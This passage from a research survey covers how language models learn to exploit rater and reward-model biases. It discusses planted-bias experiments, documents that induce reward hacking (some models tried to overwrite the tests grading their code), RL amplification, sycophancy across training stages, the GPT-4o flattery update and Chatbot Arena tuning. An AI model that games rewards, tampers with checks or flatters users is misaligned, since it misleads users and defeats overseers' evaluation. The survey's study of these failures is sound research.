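For each prompt, the researchers sampled four answers, two with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score and two without it. They counted how many biases each answer exploited, then paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often. The main result therefore holds for a second model from another company, though several of the same researchers worked on both studies.

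By contrast, finetuning on the high-scoring answers alone increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones to below its level after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have missed some answers that could have used a held-out bias but didn't, and the model would have learned from these not to use that bias. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers in a pair, so the model learns nothing about a held-out bias from a pair in which neither answer uses it.

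The contrast may also have made the task in the replication easier. The model probably produced most of the high-scoring answers when told to please a reward model, and many of the low-scoring ones without that instruction. The pairs therefore differ in roughly the way the researchers hoped the model would generalise.

The test with new biases in the prompt gave a much weaker result. Llama favoured preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than those attributed to other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence of spread is therefore stronger for biases described in the model's training data than for biases first introduced in the prompt.

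Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active both on the documents about reward models and when Llama quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films, urged users to vote or used pointless decimals. In the original Llama, this feature is active mainly on scientific and technical text, including text about machine learning. The researchers didn't test whether the feature causes the behaviour, but we would expect a shared feature if the model had learned one general policy instead of dozens of separate habits.

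### Documents about the model's own conduct

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that only describe reward hacking could change a model's behaviour. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents described a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and another described a world in which Claude never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking, and both used words related to rewards and machine learning at similar rates.

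They trained several of Anthropic's pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks with an obvious temptation. In one, the model had to list possible donors to a political campaign, knowing that only the number of names and their wealth would count. A model could do well by including rich people with no interest in donating. These are the rates of reward hacking for the two most capable models:

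| Model | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku (base model) | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The results for smaller models were less consistent. The second-largest model, for example, didn't reward hack more after the "always" documents. But in all the models, these documents made reasoning about reward more common in the scratchpad, and the increase was larger in larger models. In the XL model, such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 7.3% of answers.

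In percentage points, this result is similar to the one in Marks and colleagues' experiment. The base Haiku model's rate rose by 3.1 points after the documents, and the chatbot's rate for the held-out biases rose by 3. But the relative change is much larger for the base Haiku model, and it is hard to dismiss as noise because the "never" documents had the opposite effect.

Several differences could explain why reading had a clearer effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment. They trained pretrained models, while Marks and colleagues started with a finished chatbot that already had settled ways of answering. The marker probably held the chatbot back further. Hu and colleagues also gave their models a scratchpad, told them their overseers couldn't see it, and set tasks that invited reward hacking. Marks and colleagues used ordinary chat questions without a scratchpad. While preparing their examples,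 they had noticed that a scratchpad helped the model recall and apply the biases.

The content of the documents may matter most. Hu and colleagues' documents claimed that Claude "aims to maximize its reward function above all else". A model that learns to predict this text and then writes Claude's answers can reward hack just by playing the character as described. The documents about chocolate and variable names did mention that language models learn to exploit reward models' errors, but they contained much more about the reward models than about Claude.

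If this explanation is right, the two experiments measure different effects of pretraining. A policy learns how to exploit a rater from text about that rater's weaknesses, and text about how AI systems behave may affect whether it uses that knowledge.

Ordinary training removed much of the effect. A few models had tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code after training on the "always" documents, but none did after more realistic finetuning or reinforcement learning. Sycophancy on political questions was no higher after one kind of finetuning, but some differences remained after other kinds of training, and reward hacking was still slightly higher.

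Hu and colleagues also finetuned the models to be helpful until they rarely reasoned about reward, then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All the models learned to hack, whatever they had read, but those that had read the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often while hacking. Reward could therefore produce exploitation without the documents, but the documents influenced whether the models reached it by reasoning about reward, and the earlier finetuning had hidden this influence without removing it.

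Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They also found that training on the documents made the models somewhat less capable, which could have affected some of the comparisons.

### What invented biases leave out

Because the biases are fictional, a model can't have learned from the rest of the internet that reward models give higher scores to answers that include chocolate. Researchers can therefore compare a model that has read about a bias with one that hasn't. They can't do this for real biases, such as the preference for longer answers, because any model trained on a large amount of text has probably read about them.

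But the documents made the biases unusually easy to learn. The model saw half a million of them, all at once near the end of training, and they attributed every bias to the same famous study. Real text about how people judge is scattered and contradictory, and most of it never mentions raters. A model might connect fifty biases that all come from one Oxford study, but fail to connect people's respect for confident speakers with their reluctance to look up references.

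The invented weaknesses also belong to reward models, not people. In the fictional world, investigators had ruled out human raters as the cause. In the earlier notation, the documents described a gap between $\hat r$ and $h$, whereas rater bias is the gap between $h$ and $q$. A policy needs a belief about software to exploit the first gap, but it has to predict how a person will react to exploit the second. Text prediction should teach the second ability much more thoroughly, but no experiment with planted documents has tested this.

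In some respects, real biases should be easier to exploit, because a base model already writes many long, confident and agreeable answers but almost never adds chocolate to onion soup. That also makes it harder to tell whether selection or rater modelling is responsible for the exploitation.

The training reward was artificial too. It came from a language model that checked answers for the 47 biases, not from a real reward model, because real ones penalise these behaviours. The policy faced no quality penalty for exploiting a bias, and its answers became increasingly incoherent with longer training. In ordinary RLHF, answers that exploit a bias have to compete with better ones. So the experiment shows that training on some exploits *can* teach a model to look for others, but it doesn't estimate how often normal training would do so.

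Detecting the problem was also easier than it might be in practice. Marks and colleagues asked four teams that didn't know how the model had been trained to investigate it. Three teams had access to the training data, and all three found the cause after discovering the documents about reward models. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. A developer looking for biases absorbed from ordinary text would have the training data, but probably no single set of documents that explains all the biases.

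### Copying a weaker model's mistakes

Researchers can also choose a rater whose mistakes the model probably hasn't read about, instead of teaching the model about a rater. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used small language models as raters for much larger ones, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

They first finetuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers finetuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they finetuned the same large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

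$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is an accuracy and PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would recover nothing.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. This supports Simplicia's side, because the supervisor's limited ability led to systematic mistakes, and the student still did not fully reproduce them. The student evidently used the labels to identify the task, then relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

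The students did much worse at predicting people's choices between ChatGPT answers, the task closest to this subject. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF may scale poorly to systems that people can't evaluate. The "correct" labels in this task were also human choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict the raters' shared biases along with their sound judgements.

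The students did copy some mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. For instance, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

Copying also got worse as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns, on theoretical grounds, against training too long on weak labels. It also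 proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and the training rewarded them for doing so. This is the opposite of the effect of size that the commenter had reported to Davis. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data.

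They warn that this may not hold for human mistakes, and call the problem *imitation saliency*. A future model will probably represent human behavior clearly because its training data contains so much about it, whereas little in GPT-4's training would have led it to represent the errors of a small neural network. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* explains the original results in the same way. The correct task is easy to learn because it is already prominent in the student's representations, while the supervisor's faulty rules of thumb may not be.

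The students might therefore have succeeded partly because their raters were strange. In early experiments with different kinds of artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the mistakes were harder to imitate. The comparison with and without documents also suggests this, since the chatbot learned to exploit biases better if it had read about them first. However, the mistakes didn't come from people in either case. A more direct test would train the same student on two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes, one from a small model and one from hurried human raters. If imitation saliency is a real problem, the student should copy more of the human mistakes, and larger students might copy more of them instead of fewer.

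The most successful remedy in these experiments could also be less effective with human raters. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method works if the student's initial answers are usually correct. But a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a popular myth may start out confident in it, and the added term would then reinforce a mistake that its raters also make.

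## Whether reinforcement learning amplifies old abilities or builds new ones

In most of the training experiments so far, the starting model already did occasionally what training later made common, such as making up evidence. *Amplification* means raising the frequency of behaviour the base model already produces. If reinforcement learning only amplifies, a developer could learn before training which exploits it might bring out, by sampling many answers from the base model and looking for tricks that would fool a rater. If training also builds abilities the base model lacked, this search will miss some exploits, however careful it is.

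The exact solution of the training objective can't produce an answer that had zero probability before training. But language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so this limit matters little in practice. The practical question is whether training produces behaviour too rare to find in a practical number of samples from the original model.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program replaces the raters. It gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

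### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers succeeds. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one in 10% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. After training, the model solves the easy one in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 6%. The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts, and with 100 attempts the base model scores 93% and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on the easy problem but unable to solve the hard one.

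Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

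A model that guesses often enough will sometimes get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems from a grade-school set, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test in a set.

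They then checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, they measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. To the base model, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable as its own more typical ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. If five tokens in a 1,000-token solution each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, they would raise its perplexity by only about 3.5%, even though the chance of sampling all five would be one in a quadrillion.

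More training made the pattern stronger. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass-at-256 kept falling. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a later, smaller case of the same pattern. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered pass-at-64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained by *distillation*, in which it learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did consistently better than its base model, even at large $k$. Developers often finetune the starting model on answers that another model wrote. This can introduce habits the base model never had, so a developer looking for exploits should search the finetuned model as well as the base model.

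### Which habit wins

Even if training only amplifies existing habits, a developer would want to know which of the base model's habits it will amplify. Companies often keep their pretraining data secret, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Their pretraining text included up to three collections of worked mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format, two using computer code and one using ordinary prose.

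Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems quickly pushed each model towards a single format. This was usually the format in which the model had been most accurate, but not always the one it had used most. One model at first wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and within one pass through the training problems it had switched mostly to the rarer one.

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the more common format in the pretraining text. The new model began with a similar mixture, and its answers were more accurate in the rarer format. This time training settled on the more common format, and accuracy fell. The exact solution would on average have shifted the model towards the more accurate format, so real training went the other way. This is also a problem for the search, because a developer who sampled both models before training would have seen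 similar mixtures and had no warning that the two would settle on different formats.

Model size also affected the output format. A 1-billion-parameter model shifted to prose, while the smaller model trained on the same text shifted to code. Searching a small model to save compute may therefore point to the wrong habit in a large one.

It isn't clear how much a KL penalty preserves the habits that training makes less common. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty kept the model giving some answers in another format and stopped pass-at-64 from falling. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass-at-128 much worse.

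### Training on coin tosses

A reward that contains no information can also change what a model does. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models got better at mathematics with rewards that were random, depended only on formatting, or favoured wrong answers, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

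There are three competing explanations. One is that common training algorithms favor habits the model already has, because they cap how far a single update can raise a token's probability, say to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% hits the cap at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never hit it because probabilities stop at 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the cap cuts off some of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common habits become more common. On this account, random rewards strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in something like computer code, which happened to help with mathematics.

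Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the set, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the main result and also found that the Qwen base models do much worse when the prompt uses their official chat format. Their measured accuracy before training is therefore probably too low, and some of the apparent improvement may just come from the model adapting to the prompt format.

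The remaining explanation is that strong models of any family gain from random rewards, and that the cap's bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that capped training on random rewards mostly changes how varied a model's answers are. It also says that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. The question is still open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models.

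Any of these explanations is a reason to be careful about blaming raters. If a chatbot becomes more flattering during RLHF, the raters may have rewarded flattery, but a model with a strong enough habit of flattering could also have become more flattering even if flattery had no effect on the reward. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure the raters' preferences separately.

### Evidence that training adds something

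*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training has trouble adding abilities. The algorithm learns from sampled answers, so a problem with no correct sample gives it nothing to reinforce. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples eight answers each time the problem comes up, at least one will be correct about once every 1,250 times. A curriculum might avoid this by training the model on easier problems first, until it sometimes solves the hard ones.

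Longer training might also help build new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training can find solutions the base model doesn't produce no matter how many times it is sampled. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the weaker claim that longer training can keep improving accuracy. After one run had apparently stopped improving, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But such a rise could still come from amplifying existing abilities. The same study examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all of them when sampled 64 times on each.

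The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks with many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that look up information with tools and then use it. The trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found the opposite. Training had favoured the base model's strategies that more often led to a correct answer, and most of the improvement was in how the model used the information it retrieved.

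It may seem odd that reweighting old strategies can produce a new ability, but a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in ten billion attempts, so no search would ever find a success. If training on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, the model completes the long task 35% of the time. Each step is a plain case of amplification, but for any practical purpose the whole is new. (It is also a long way from the base model, at a KL divergence of roughly 18 nats.)

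The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Accuracy with one attempt can improve whether training amplifies old abilities or builds new ones, and even pass-at-$k$ only shows what is new at that $k$. Short runs on a fixed set of problems mostly strengthen existing abilities, while longer runs and curricula are more likely to add new ones. Results from Qwen often fail to replicate on Llama, and "base" models are not always comparable, since Yue and colleagues' programming comparisons began from models that developers had already finetuned. For exploiting raters' biases, the kind of task probably matters most, because a long conversation is more like a series of actions than a single mathematics answer.

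### Agreement before any ratings

Research on sycophancy comes closest to a search for exploits in base models. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had imaginary users describe themselves, state an opinion and ask the model for its own. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

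Text prediction could plausibly teach a model to agree with its user, since people online often talk to others who share their views. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models and found that agreement grew with size in the base models too. Finetuning on instructions, without any ratings, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. The finetuned models would even agree that 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did, although nearly all of them rejected such claims otherwise. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, he found little or no sycophancy.

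Two studies from 2026 used open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three models across these stages. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers. On the opinion test, 50% would be neutral.

| Test | Model | Base | After finetuning on example answers | After preference training | Final |
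|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
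| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training, the stage that uses comparisons between answers, raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was OLMo 3's 11.7-point rise on the opinion test, during a final stage of RLVR. That rise is hard to attribute directly to raters who like agreement.

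Raters could still be a source of the sycophancy, though. Yang and colleagues point out that more powerful chatbots wrote many of the example answers, and those chatbots had already been through preference training. So some of the sycophancy in the second column of figures may have started with raters at another company. Judging by the models' internal activity, the winning answers in all three models' comparison data also leaned more towards sycophancy than the losing ones. Preference training may have had little effect because it used 7 to 43 times fewer examples than the finetuning before it.

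### Two kinds of giving in

Yao and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted changed answers. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how hard the user's suggestion pushes it and how firmly it already held the answer. Yao and colleagues measured firmness as a *gap*, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model's own answer is than the suggested one. A suggestion changes the answer only if it reduces the gap to zero or below.

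Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the user's answer 30%, a gap of 0.5 in natural log probability. After further training, the probabilities are 90% and 5%, a gap of 2.9. If the user's suggestion shifts the gap by 1.5 toward the user's answer in both models, only the base model switches answers. The trained model looks less sycophantic, even though the suggestion shifted it just as much.

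They applied this to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model moved towards it, and further for a professor than for a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training seldom changed the direction of such comparisons, which agreed between base and final models in 196 of 200 cases. (Much of the movement had nothing to do with deference. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement.)

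The results differed when the models were challenged after they had answered. The base models mostly kept their correct answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. This tendency had already appeared after finetuning on example answers, and preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 series. Yang and colleagues' base models gave in far more often, but they faced a series of arguments and invented citations, and a language model judged their free-form replies.

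Yao and colleagues conclude that giving in to a bare challenge "cannot be called an amplification" of what base models do. That seems too strong, because they recorded only each model's most likely answer. A base model that drops its answer in one sample out of ten would be recorded as never dropping it, yet that is often enough for reinforcement learning, which trains on samples, to amplify the behaviour. Repeating the experiment with a pass-at-k measure, which draws several samples per question, would show whether the behaviour was absent or only uncommon.

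### What a search of the base model would miss

Even if training can only amplify existing behavior, that is little reassurance if a base model already shares the user's opinion 72% of the time. By the formula for two classes of answer, raising agreement from 72% to 93% takes a $\beta\Delta$ of about 1.6. An exploit that starts at one in a million would need a $\beta\Delta$ about ten times as large to reach 93%. Confident bluffing and references that nobody checks are also common in human text, so their starting rates should be closer to that of agreement than to one in a million.

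The model can usually produce good answers too, and the reward determines whether they are selected over bad ones. Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers for each. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always prefers the truth would still have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, while Claude 2's reward model did so about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the batch contained a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

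Rarer exploits are harder to rule out. If a trick appears in one answer out of 10,000, a developer who reads 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while a training run that samples a million answers will produce it about a hundred times. The developer also has to recognise it, which is harder than in mathematics, where a program marks every sample, because an exploit is by definition an answer that looks good to a rater. Reading only the samples that the reward model scores highest would make the developer more likely to see the trick, but someone would still have to look up the references.

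The base model seems to limit which exploits training produces. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments with faulty automatic graders in which a Llama model, unlike Qwen models of similar size, was hard to train to exploit the fault, even after researchers had primed it to do so.

But this limit may be weaker for raters than results from mathematics suggest. A nearly correct proof earns no reward, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A reward model scores every answer, and a slightly more persuasive answer scores slightly higher. Over many rounds of training, these small differences can add up to a large change in behavior. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, each round started from the model the last one produced, and a model that had behaved well almost everywhere came to encourage drug use.

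The search can also miss knowledge that a model doesn't yet use. The chatbot that had read about invented biases barely changed its answers until training rewarded it for exploiting some of them, and then it exploited others too, so sampling it beforehand would have given little warning. A short training run might give more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards in this way to test how much further training could improve a model's mathematical performance without any feedback on correctness. A developer could similarly train a copy of the starting model for a few hundred steps against a deliberately careless simulated rater and see which tricks appear first.

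## What has been seen in deployed systems

A developer who skips such a trial run may discover the tricks only after release. Released products show what happens when models are trained on ratings from millions of people, but they are poor evidence about cause. The best evidence would be a comparison of two copies of a product that differed only in the ratings used to train them, and no public case includes one. The closest thing to it is a company's own account of an update that went wrong.

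### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

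OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave much more detail. It said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably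 amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A weighted sum shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below a plain one on the primary signal but 1 point above it on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.2 points overall. If it has 60%, flattery gains 0.1. At $\beta = 5$, a model that starts out flattering users in 20% of its answers would end up at about 8% with the first weighting and 29% with the second. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

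The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

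The A/B test was badly suited to catching a problem with the thumbs data, because both relied on ordinary users' immediate reactions. If people like being agreed with, a model that has learned to agree will do well on both. The expert testers, who judged the model partly by OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, did notice that something was wrong.

This is the strongest of the public cases as evidence about cause, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and had little to gain from admitting that its users' approval had misled it. But it changed several things together, and neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

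The accounts also don't show that GPT-4o modelled its users. Sampled answers vary in how flattering they are, so reinforcing the more flattering ones would have been enough to make the model sycophantic. Memory is a possible exception, because a record of past conversations gives a model information about what a particular user will reward, much as the user histories did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

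Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block launches over behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover, such as a false reference they never check.

### How users rate answers that take their side

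OpenAI didn't publish figures on how strongly its users favoured agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured this preference in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the reading experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the live experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

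In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the supportive answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the reading experiment, people who saw the supportive reply rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live experiment, the figures were 25% and 10%. Participants mentioned objectivity about as often whichever chatbot they had used, so they don't seem to have recognised the flattery. Cheng and colleagues later published a version of the study in *Science*.

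The reading experiment comes close to measuring rater bias directly, because people preferred the answer that contradicted the forum's verdict. The live experiment had no outside verdict on who was right. It also compared approval with disapproval, so a balanced reply might have scored nearly as well as a supportive one.

A 9% higher rating could lead to a large change in a model's answers after training. Judging by the confidence interval in the live experiment, a randomly chosen user of the supportive chatbot would, about 59% of the time, give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot. If raters preferred supportive answers at that rate when choosing between two answers, and nothing else in the reward opposed it, training at $\beta = 5$ would raise the share of supportive answers from 20% to about 61%.

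### Models tuned to win votes

Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, in spring 2025. It ranked second, but Meta released a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's announcement, also quoted by Willison, did mention an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries.

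The standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site's operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when the site's adjustment for style was switched on.

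This is good evidence that a developer can win votes by tuning a model for them, though the ranks exaggerate the difference because many models have nearly equal scores. It is weaker evidence about how the tuning won votes, because Meta hasn't explained what it did to the experimental version. That version may also have been better at conversation. Adjusting for style lowered its rank by only three places, so length and formatting may account for only part of its advantage. Any prediction of what voters would like may have come from Meta's engineers rather than the model.

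A company can also get a high score without training on votes, by entering many versions and releasing the one that does best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4. Choosing among variants by their scores is best-of-N applied to whole models, with votes as the reward.

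Part of the winner's advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, and these scored 1052 and 1069. The margins of error imply that chance typically moved each score by about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a larger model that they submitted scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

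Arena, as the site now calls itself, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected noise. It put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this benefit disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that the paper's simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked. (The paper gives two different sizes for the gain, roughly 100 points from 10 variants and roughly 50 from 20.)

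Arena is right that collecting new votes removes luck, but it doesn't remove a bias that voters share. If one of the 27 variants scored well because it flattered people, it would keep scoring well. Arena replied that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", which assumes that people vote for the better model. Arena also said little about incentives in its reply. It had stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, and Willison answered that a company can still test dozens of models and release the top scorer.

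Singh and colleagues also finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. With no Arena data, it beat a Llama model in 23.5% of comparisons on difficult Arena prompts. With 30% it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. The improvement was specific to Arena's kind of question, since the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

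Arena pointed out that GPT-4o, rather than human voters, judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't establish that the model learned to exploit voters. Some of the gain may also come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Before the 2026 models came out, sycophancy was common across the industry. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 chatbots between March and August 2025 on 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the chatbots said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

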